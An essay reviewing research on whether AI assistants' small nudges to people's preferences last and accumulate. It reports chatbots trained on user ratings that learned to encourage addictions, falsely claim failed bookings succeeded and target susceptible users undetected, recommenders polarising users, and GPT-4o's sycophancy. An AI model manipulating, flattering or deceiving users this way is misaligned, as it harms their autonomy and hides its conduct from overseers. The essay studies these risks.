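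Someone who changed her mind in an argument knows when it happened and what the other side said, so she can look up the claims or ask a friend what is wrong with them. If the claims are true, writers such as Ammann may see nothing to correct. But someone who mistakes an autocomplete suggestion for her own idea has no reason to check it. The argument about unrecoverable drift therefore depends more on the autocomplete results than on the larger and more thorough studies of debate.

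### An experiment that would settle it

Existing experiments do not show whether slight influences work at all. In nearly all those that measured a change in people's views or choices, researchers told the AI to push in one direction, and it often pushed hard. The claim about drift concerns far slighter influences, such as an assistant that favours one side 55 percent of the time. A better experiment would randomly assign people to assistants with different strengths of bias, from none through barely perceptible to constant.

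The study would also ask about something people actually have to choose, such as how to spend the next three weekends, and record their preferences some weeks beforehand. One group would read the same suggestions as plain text over the same period, to make the comparison with the static list fair. After making their choices, participants would be paid for accurate answers to separate questions about whether the assistant favored some options, whether anyone meant to steer them and how much their own ranking had changed. People with a neutral assistant would answer the same questions, to show how often people report bias when there isn't any.

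The crucial test would compare each person's estimate of how much she had changed with the recorded change. If people who said they had not changed had changed as much as everyone else, and could guess no better than chance whether their assistant was neutral, the influence would count as unnoticed for this question. The sceptics would have the stronger case if the shift occurred mainly among people who acknowledged it, or disappeared when the assistant's bias became hard to detect.

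Such a study is feasible. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, a conventional test needs about 2,300 people per group to reliably detect a shift of a tenth of a point, and fewer if it uses the earlier measurements. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited three times that number in total. Ideally, nobody on the team would have worked on the earlier autocomplete experiments, and the team would question the same participants again some weeks later to see whether any of the shift remained.

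## Do small shifts last and add up?

A shift measured in a survey a few minutes after someone finishes writing may disappear within days. If it does, the woman's assistant would have no earlier shift to add to.

### Why retention matters so much

The following model is only an illustration and comes from no study. Suppose an assistant shifts a person's preference by an amount d each day, and she keeps a share r, the retention, of the shift she had built up by the day before. Her total shift S then follows this rule:

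S(today) = r × S(yesterday) + d

If r is less than 1, her total after n days is

S = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

which gets closer and closer to d/(1 − r). At that ceiling, she loses as much each day as the assistant adds.

The table uses a d of 0.01 standard deviations, a twentieth of what psychologists call a small effect. It shows the result after a year for someone who started out average. The last column gives her rank among 100 people whose preferences have not changed.

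| Retention per day | Time for half a shift to fade | Total after a year | Her rank among 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 7 days | 0.10 | 54th |
| 0.99 | About 69 days | 0.97 | 83rd |
| 1 | Never | 3.65 | Beyond all of them |

The daily push is the same in every row, so the dispute is largely about retention.

A daily shift of 0.01 is too small for ordinary experiments to detect, because a conventional test would need about 157,000 people per group. Even the independent replications of priming are not precise enough to rule out a shift that small. Neither showing that single effects are tiny nor multiplying a tiny effect by 365 can therefore settle whether small shifts last and add up.

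Real preferences will not follow the model exactly. The push may weaken with repetition, as liking does after 10 to 20 encounters with the same thing. The shift may also reinforce itself through the loop Franklin and colleagues describe, and keep growing after the suggestions stop. In the model, that would mean a retention above 1 and no ceiling on the shift.

### How quickly persuasion fades

Most of the evidence on retention comes from people who argued with an AI once and answered the same question again later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had people in Britain discuss political issues with models told to persuade them. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original shift. If the shift fades at a constant rate, about 97 percent of it remains from one day to the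 next. At that rate, daily shifts of 0.01 standard deviations could build up to about a third of a standard deviation.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a longer follow-up to the contest between AI and elite debaters. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers report that 14 percent of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

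If people went on losing 3 percent of a shift each day, almost nothing would remain after ten months. Most of a shift therefore seems to fade within weeks, while a small part lasts much longer. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it matters because the lasting part can accumulate. If 14 percent of every shift stayed for good and the rest vanished overnight, a year of daily shifts of 0.01 standard deviations would add up to about half a standard deviation. The confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the year's total could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 standard deviations.

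A slight nudge may also fade faster than an argument. The AI in the debating contest made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and people can remember a claim for years, whereas a reordered list gives them nothing to remember. Seeing other people's opinions is a lighter influence than an argument, and in a 2014 study by Huang, Kendrick and Yu, the resulting conformity lasted no more than three days. If each shift disappears after three days, daily pushes of 0.01 can never add up to more than 0.03.

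Effects on behaviour may be even shorter-lived. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the people in their charity experiment another chance to donate about four and a half months after the first, and could no longer detect any effect of the AI's appeal.

### A month of daily conversations

A study of a single conversation cannot show whether shifts add up, even with a long follow-up. Testing that requires people to use an AI system repeatedly. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day experiment, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both AI and a human.

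| Topics | Would choose AI, first day → last day | Would choose a human, first day → last day |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Across all participants, the effect size was 0.12 in each direction, below the usual threshold for a small effect. Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. The non-personal group fits that conclusion, but the open-ended group moved towards AI almost as much as the personal group, even though under 10 percent of its conversations were for emotional support, compared with 43 percent in the personal group. Either a little personal talk is enough, or something else about free conversation also matters. The open-ended group's move away from humans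 was not significantly larger than the non-personal group's.

This is closer to the woman's situation than the shopping or autocomplete experiments, because the AI wasn't promoting a side. It is also less clear that anything went wrong, because people who tried talking to ChatGPT about their problems may simply have discovered that it was better at this than they had expected.

The experiment also doesn't show that the shift accumulated, because the researchers asked about preferences only at the start and the end. A rise of 6.5 points in 28 days could continue or level off. If nothing faded, the share choosing AI grew by about 0.23 points a day, and at that pace everyone would choose AI within a year. If a tenth of the shift faded each day, the rise was already within half a point of its ceiling of 6.9 points.

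Shi and colleagues' laboratory experiments give some reason to expect the second. People had one five-minute chat with either an AI or a stranger about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI the next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to the stranger. This gap of about 25 points is far larger than the change over the whole month. The gap and the monthly change are not strictly comparable, because the laboratory question offered only a stranger as the alternative and the chats with strangers also drew people towards humans. Still, much of the month's effect could have come from the first few conversations.

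The month-long experiment enrolled 2,539 people, but the researchers excluded more than half, many for missing daily tasks. People who enjoyed using ChatGPT may have been more likely to keep going. The researchers also describe no follow-up after the last day, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of any shift lasts after people stop using ChatGPT.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, measured preferences every week, so their results show more about how preferences changed over time. For three weeks, 1,364 people either talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or belonged to a control group without one. The sycophantic AI agreed with people and supported their views. People who talked with it were more inclined than the neutral group to ask AI for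 advice instead of close friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The difference appeared early and then persisted. In the model, a shift levels off this soon only if retention is low. Another possible explanation is that people formed a view of the AI in the first few sessions and saw no reason to revise it.

People did, however, feel more and more understood by the AI, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. This feeling rose most steeply with the sycophantic AI. People who used that version also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. The woman might have been in a similar position in March, still going on the walks but enjoying them a little less.

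### Whether the push gets stronger

In the model, each day's push is equally strong, but an assistant might become more persuasive as people come to trust it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants felt closer to the chatbot over successive sessions, found it more competent and told it more about themselves, whichever version they used. Growing closeness would strengthen the push if people accept more suggestions from a chatbot they feel close to, but the study did not establish that they do.

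Knowing more about a person seems to make a model only slightly more persuasive. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models information about each participant increased their persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average. But the models had just one conversation with each person, so they could not learn from months of that person's choices.

A stronger push doesn't always have a larger effect either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reports trials with 3,534 people that varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with its users. A moderate setting produced the most attachment. Over four weeks, how much people wanted to continue also diverged from how much they enjoyed the conversations. That kind of drift might be easier to correct than the woman's, because someone who keeps wanting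 conversations she doesn't much enjoy has a reason to object.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

One experiment appears to show a shift that did not fade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight actions were, on a scale from 1 to 9. In one of these, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the actions, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the rating, and for the other four it chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. Participants then rated the action again, and 47 of them rated it a third time about two weeks later.

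The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The average ratings of the 47 people who returned were as follows.

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the further drop of 0.17 in the leniency ratings was not statistically significant, and the ratings that followed a neutral chat dropped by the same amount.

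A more serious problem is that the chatbot always argued high ratings down and low ones up. Someone who gives an unusually high rating will tend to give a lower one the next time, because part of the first rating was chance, and unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. This effect, called regression to the mean, would look exactly like persuasion here.

Teng and colleagues say they excluded this explanation by looking at the neutral-chat actions that people had also rated above 5. Those ratings did not change straight after the chat, which supports their claim. Over the next two weeks, however, these ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had persuaded people to lower held steady. Teng and colleagues take this steadiness as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the two sets of ratings also moved closer together, so the effect shrank relative to the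 fairest comparison available. The paper's check compares the first rating with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third, which would have shown how much of the effect remained.

Even the immediate result has another possible explanation. Participants had 13 seconds to give their first rating, so spending five minutes discussing the manager might have led them to moderate a hasty judgement even if the chatbot hadn't taken a side. The neutral chats can't rule this out because they were about other subjects. An experimenter could address both problems by randomly assigning which side the chatbot argues for.

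The claim that participants were unaware of the influence is weaker still. Teng and colleagues inferred this because participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But someone can find a chatbot as convincing about nepotism as about cats and still realise that it is arguing for a position. It is also unclear whether anybody's values changed, because participants' views on how severely to punish the same actions hardly moved. The study offers some evidence that a short conversation can still affect a judgement two weeks later, but it doesn't test whether such effects add up, because participants discussed each action only once.

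### Bias that grows from trial to trial

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) recorded a shift as it built up. They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it classified sets as "more sad" 65 percent of the time.

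The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. Answers about unsettled preferences are probably inconsistent too, so a system that learns from them could exaggerate a slight leaning that many people share.

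Fifty new people then judged 300 sets of faces in six blocks. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. The important measure is the first answer, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that set. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7 percent in the first block to 61.4 percent in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

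In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, alongside an algorithm whose estimates were about 25 percentage points too high. Their own estimates rose by roughly one point per block over five blocks. Other participants used both an accurate and a biased algorithm. They thought the accurate one had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally.

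These experiments show that an influence can grow with repetition while people underestimate it. But they took place within single sessions, and Glickman and Sharot say that researchers still need to test how long the bias lasts. By the last block of the faces task, people were also close to the network's own 65 percent, and someone learning from a network has no reason to go beyond it. The network's position therefore limits how far people shift, even if they forget nothing. Repeatedly retraining the network on people's new answers could move that limit, but in this experiment the influence passed only once from one group of people through the network to another.

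The tasks also had right answers, and it makes sense to learn from an algorithm that seems better at them. When the researchers said the network's answers came from another person, the increase was less than half as large. An assistant has no comparable authority on whether the woman enjoys walking, though it may seem to have some on whether a walk will be wet or tiring.

### One person or many

Glickman and Sharot argue that even temporary effects could matter because so many people use AI. In their third experiment, people looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, three at a time for a second and a half. White men appeared in 85 percent of the pictures. Before seeing them, people picked a White man as the likeliest financial manager in 32.4 percent of cases, and afterwards in 38.2 percent. A shift like that could affect a hiring decision made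 the same afternoon, even if it disappeared overnight.

A small effect can add up across many people without adding up over time in any one of them. Suppose an assistant with ten million users persuades one in a hundred of them to stay in on a particular Saturday. That keeps 100,000 people at home, but by Sunday every one of them may want exactly what they wanted before. The total comes from multiplying a small effect by the number of people. The claim about unrecoverable drift multiplies it by the number of days in one person's life, which is valid only if the effects last. Evidence that AI could swing a close election is therefore not evidence that it could change what someone cares about.

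An average can also hide differences between people, who may even move in opposite directions under the same influence. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with chatbots that used the same facts but appealed to different values. On average, people's views shifted in the direction their chatbot favoured. But a third of the conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of the liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, hardening their original positions. If that happened every day, two people could drift far apart while the average barely moved. The study was exploratory and covered one conversation on one issue, so it can only suggest that this is possible.

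### How to measure retention under repeated nudges

Researchers have begun to follow people for longer. Existing studies often measure only the immediate effect of one exposure, and *Talk2AI* (2026) responds with a dataset of persuasive conversations collected in several waves. To measure how much of a shift lasts, though, researchers would have to vary how long the nudges continue and then stop them.

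In such a study, everyone would use the same assistant every day for six months. One group would have a neutral version throughout. A second would receive slight nudges for 28 days and a third for 84 days, and both would then switch to the neutral version. Each nudged group would be split at random, regardless of people's first answers, with half nudged towards one option and half towards its opposite. Comparing the halves would cancel out regression to the mean and any general effect of using an assistant, such as the one Shi and colleagues found.

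If each day's nudge shifted people by 0.01 standard deviations, the model predicts these shifts in each half.

| Retention per day | After 28 days of nudges | After 84 days of nudges | 28 days after the 84 days end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | Less than 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The two halves move in opposite directions, so the difference between them is twice the figure in the table. Even with a retention of 0.9, they would be 0.2 standard deviations apart at the end of the 84 days, which a conventional test can reliably detect with about 400 people in each half.

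The researchers should record real choices as well as ratings. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour are uncorrelated. In that study, supplying information was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the least effective at getting people to sign a petition. People who answer the same question every month may also remember what they said and stick to it, so it would be better to question a different random sample at each date and compare their answers with a record from before the study.

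If the shift levelled off within weeks and disappeared soon after the nudges stopped, the sceptics would be right about nudges of this strength. If it was still growing after 84 days and most of it remained a month later, the theorists would have the better case. If it kept growing after the nudges stopped, mainly among people who had acted on the suggestions, that would be evidence for the loop that Franklin and colleagues describe.

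The last two outcomes would also be an ethical problem, because participants could go home with preferences they had not chosen and did not want corrected. Researchers could reduce the harm by testing a preference that matters little, such as which of two parks to walk in, and by nudging people back at the end. But people may change their minds about parks more easily than about their friends, so the result might not apply to the preferences that matter most.

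## Does training push an AI to steer in one direction?

How far the woman moves in a year depends on whether her assistant's influences point the same way, as well as on how long each one lasts. If each day's push is again 0.01 standard deviations and nothing fades, a year of pushes in one direction moves her 3.65 standard deviations. If a coin flip decides each day whether the push is towards staying in or going out, she typically ends the year only about 0.19 from where she started. If she keeps 99 percent of her shift from one day to the next, she moves 0.97 with pushes in one direction and typically about 0.07 with coin flips.

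The pushes don't all have to go in the same direction. If their effects don't fade, an assistant that pushes her towards staying in on 55 percent of days and towards going out on the rest would move her by about 0.37 over a year. That is roughly twice the typical shift if a coin flip chose the direction each day.

An AI could steer people steadily in one direction because its training objective rewards changing their preferences, because the model has a slant that all its users encounter, or because of instructions from the operator, the company that runs the service. Operators give their instructions after training, but training teaches the model to follow them.

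### An objective that rewards changed preferences

Suppose a recommender system can show a user either A or B and earns a point whenever she clicks. She clicks on A with probability 0.6, however often she sees it. She clicks on B with probability 0.5 at first, but each time she sees B the probability rises by 0.05, up to a limit of 0.9. The expected numbers of clicks are as follows.

| Recommendations | Always show A | Always show B |
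|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 16.2 |

A system that plans one step ahead shows A. Over five steps the two policies earn the same number of clicks, and over any longer period showing B earns more. A system that plans twenty steps ahead will therefore turn her into someone who likes B, unless its designers penalise it for changing her interests. It only has to learn that showing B now brings more clicks later, and can do this without intending to manipulate her or having a concept of a preference. This is Yudkowsky's point about user maximisation, extended over time.

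The change may be harmless, for example if B is a kind of music that takes getting used to. But the system would do the same if B were something she later regretted, as long as she kept clicking.

The incentive depends on retention, as drift does. If her new interest in B disappeared before the next recommendation, her probability of clicking on B would stay at 0.5, and A would be the better choice however many steps the system looked ahead. A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to change her interests, but it could still change them. If it tried B three times as an experiment, her probability of clicking on B would reach 0.65, and it would recommend B from then on.

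### Hidden incentives and user tampering

Researchers studied this incentive in recommender systems before chatbots became common. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a system scored on how well it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because it makes better predictions or because its users become easier to predict, either through changes in their interests or because less predictable users leave. Many training methods ignore a system's effects on its future users, so the system doesn't pursue the second way of raising its score. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden and tested what might reveal it.

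In one test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent trained to maximise only the current round's reward should never cooperate, and agents trained in the ordinary way almost never did. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and added an outer loop that regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Agents that had been cooperating were already getting the extra points when the researchers compared scores, so they tended to survive. In large populations, cooperation often took over, even though each agent was still learning only from the current round.

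Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, in which seeing an article always made a simulated user more interested in similar ones. Adding the outer loop made the system accurate sooner and made users' interests drift faster and further. They tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners between environments, so that each learner's investment benefited a different learner. This worked in the game but not in the recommender.

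Ordinary product development can contain a similar loop. A company may train its models on users' immediate responses, then test several versions and keep the one that performs best. If the test runs long enough for users' preferences to change, a version may perform best because it changed them.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) called this problem "user tampering". By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. In their simulation, a system made 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. They assumed that showing partisan users articles from the opposing side would make them click more on their own side's articles, an effect that research on social media suggests.

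The system learned a strategy with three stages. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring her politics. It then showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on, and spent the second half showing her the left-wing articles she had become keener to read. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but didn't use the strategy on centrists because it could not polarise them. It also used the strategy on users who had not appeared in training.

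The system gained little by polarising users. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. But each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, the system settled on the polarising strategy. So a system may manipulate people even when a policy that doesn't would earn almost as much reward. Both studies assumed that recommendations affect users in the way their systems exploited, so they don't show that real recommendations do.

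### Chatbots trained on user ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) extended the question to language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it further on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Conversations lasted one or two turns. Out of every 160 conversations, the training reinforced the ten rated highest and discouraged the ten rated lowest.

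The simulated users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, asked for a booking that failed, asked whether to try something risky, or asked about politics. They tended to rate certain harmful replies highly. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging addictions and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. It also learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The remarks about rain in the invented example would work the same way.

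In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Background notes described the susceptible users as gullible, but the chatbot could learn to target them without that description. In a version with equal numbers of each type, it learned faster when the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. When the notes and opening messages were identical, the chatbot could tell users apart only from the rest of the conversation. It still behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users, compared with 20 percent of those with others.

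Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on general safety tests but had little effect on its harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up 75 percent of the training data. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and talked more users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect the targeting, because the chatbot scored the same as before training when 2 percent of users were susceptible.

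These results show that training on ratings can push a chatbot consistently in one direction, but most of them don't involve changes in users' preferences. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user. The chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. Each conversation was with a new user, so an effect that lasted until the next conversation could not improve the chatbot's ratings. The setting with risky choices is closer to the A/B example. Users who took the risk had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

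In a later paper, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models, with half the users susceptible. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated susceptible users than others. Larger models showed a smaller gap in the therapy setting, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm, but a larger gap in the settings with risky choices and political questions, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

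Much of the difference came from the prompts. When the researchers told the models in the risky-choice setting that they were therapists, the link between size and harm no longer held. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit cue for caution, but they are also better at noticing when a user wants validation and giving it. Two medium-sized models without safety training were about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, so safety training seems to explain the protection better than size does.

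The training method probably matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues trained models by comparing five replies to the same message, a method that mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say. The earlier method picked extremes from 160 conversations, so it could reinforce a single rare harmful reply. An incentive in the ratings therefore predicts behaviour poorly unless we also know how the system learns. The users in this study were again simulated, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading assistants.

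### Training on real reactions

Meta has tried this kind of training on real people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of the company's assistant that were trained partly to attract "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to a message. Users give a heart to about one message in a thousand. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

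| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, because people often give closing messages a heart. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

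So training on real reactions can push a deployed assistant in a direction its developers did not choose. But heart reactions don't show whether anyone's preferences changed. The goodbyes also suggest a short-sighted objective, since a system rewarded for keeping people for months would have little reason to end conversations early. Han and colleagues list retention among the signals they would like to explore, though they warn that long-term signals can be much harder to model.

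### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, the company responded by changing the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

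OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It adds that ChatGPT's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI published this early assessment without data, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

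OpenAI's decision to launch the update resembles the outer loop in the 2020 experiments. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment. It released the update because users in a small trial liked it.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may well reduce flattery, which people can tire of. But in the A/B example, a longer horizon makes B the better choice.

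### A slant that all users share

A model can also push people in one direction when nobody gains from it. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a habit in its default personality reached a very large number of them. Training can exaggerate such habits even when it doesn't reward influence, as it did in Glickman and Sharot's network. Röttger and colleagues found such habits in ordinary assistants.

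The same AI habit can move people in different directions. Flattery, for example, encourages each user in her own opinions, so it could push one person steadily to the left and another to the right. Drift depends on whether the push is consistent over one person's life.

A model with a fixed opinion can pull the woman only as far as its own position, as with the network in the faces experiment, but a flattering model can shift with her and endorse each new position she takes. In the GPT-4o episode, training made a widely used model more flattering, but the update was live for only a few days, and OpenAI did not say in its accounts whether anyone's views changed.

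### Instructions from an operator

An operator can give an AI a direction in a single sentence, as Salvi and colleagues did when they told a chatbot to promote sponsored books. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) tested how often language models follow instructions to support or challenge a claim. The models complied in about 60 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the model, against a baseline of 50 percent. The instructions affected their answers much more than the user's stated belief did. An operator who wants a particular slant may therefore be able to override a model's tendency to agree with the user.

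A model may follow a hidden incentive and still have little effect on people. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants talked to chatbots, some of which had a hidden incentive. Across all conditions, beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, regardless of direction, but the standardised effect was only about 0.15, probably because many of the moves cancelled out. These figures combine manipulative and harmless chatbots, so they don't isolate the effect of the hidden incentive.

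An operator's influence can last as long as its commercial interest does. If a film service ran the woman's assistant, a written instruction could make the assistant favour films every weekend for years without any further training. An investigator with access to that instruction could read it, but a slant that emerged from training leaves no such document.

### Reasons to expect a weak push

Sceptics can point out that developers rarely seem to train assistants on how a user's preferences change over time. OpenAI describes rating a model's responses to a prompt, and Meta's reward predicted the reaction to a single message. Neither company describes rewarding its model for what one person came to want over several months. Even training that covers whole conversations can have a different aim. *UserRL* (2025) trains agents over many turns with simulated users but rewards them for progress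 on a task.

Long-term influence is also hard for a model to learn. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was so unstable that harmful behaviour did not increase significantly beyond what one or two steps produced. Paid raters are also harder to target than users, because a model generally has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

Finally, the most alarming results come from simulated users whose weaknesses the researchers wrote themselves. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real people would have to respond as these users did, since 2 percent was enough in the simulations. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. That study makes it more plausible that models would game human feedback, but it isn't evidence of lasting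 change in what people want.

The sceptics' case is strongest against the idea that an AI would run what looks like a deliberate campaign to reshape one person over months. It is weaker against selection between versions, which can favour influence even when each version learned only from immediate reactions. It also does not rule out influence from shared habits or operators' instructions, since neither requires the AI to plan far ahead.

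### Evidence from deployed systems

A company could test for an incentive to influence users by training two versions of an assistant that differ only in the period of user reactions that the reward covers. One would learn from immediate reactions and the other from the same user's reactions over the next three months. The company would then randomly assign users to the two versions, while another group kept the existing assistant as a baseline.

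Before starting, researchers would identify which requests the assistant handles best, such as requests for films rather than group walks. They would also record people's preferences outside the assistant, at the beginning and the end. Otherwise they might mistake better advice for influence, because a version trained on people's later reactions could simply have learned what helps them in the long run. If that version moved people further towards the requests the assistant handles best, and made suggestions that succeeded only because people had moved, its training objective would be one source of the push in that direction.

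Varying the training horizon and the operator's instructions separately would help to tell the sources apart.

| Source of the direction | With a longer training horizon | Without the operator's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Objective that rewards changed preferences | Stronger push | Little difference |
| Slant shared by all users | Little difference | Little difference |
| Operator's instructions | Little difference | Push disappears |

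The researchers would have to examine both the assistant's behaviour and its effect on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India that measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. A deployed assistant might use such tactics often with no effect, or steadily influence people with suggestions that nobody would call manipulative.

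An assistant could behave well with 98 percent of users and badly with the rest, so averages would not be enough. The company would need to look separately at the conversations with the highest rewards and at the people whose preferences changed most.

A popular assistant should have enough users for a test to detect even a small shift in preferences. To reliably detect a rise from 50 to 51 percent in the share of people who choose a film over a walk, a conventional test needs about 39,000 people per group, a tiny fraction of such an assistant's users. Outside researchers could recruit that many people with enough money, but only the developer can retrain the assistant with a different time horizon and inspect the conversations it learned from.

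## Can a person whose preferences have drifted find the way back?

Suppose an assistant steadily pushed the woman towards staying in, and enough of each shift lasted for the next to build on it. She could still recover if something led her to question the result. But gradual change can go undetected even if she never misses a regular check of the assistant's work against what she wants.

### A review that never objects

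Suppose she reviews the assistant at the end of every month. She objects if its results are more than 0.3 from what she now wants, on a scale that runs from weekends outdoors to weekends at home. Each month the results move 0.1 towards home, and her preference moves with them.

| End of month | Distance from what she now wants | Distance from what she wanted at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
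| 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 0 | 2.4 |

At every review the results match her preference perfectly, so she never objects, even though after two years both are 2.4 from where they began. If she had written down her preference at the start of the first month and compared the results with that record, she would have objected in the fourth month.

The monthly review measures only how far her preference lags behind the results. If her preference lagged by two months, the gap would settle at 0.2 and she would still not object. A system that moved the results by the same 2.4 in six months, with her preference one month behind, would fail its first review. Comparing the results with a recent record of her preferences doesn't help much either, because the results are never more than 0.3 from what she wanted three months earlier.

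An old record can show that her preferences have changed, but it would show the same change if she had simply grown out of group walks. In December she might therefore read her January entry, smile and throw it away.

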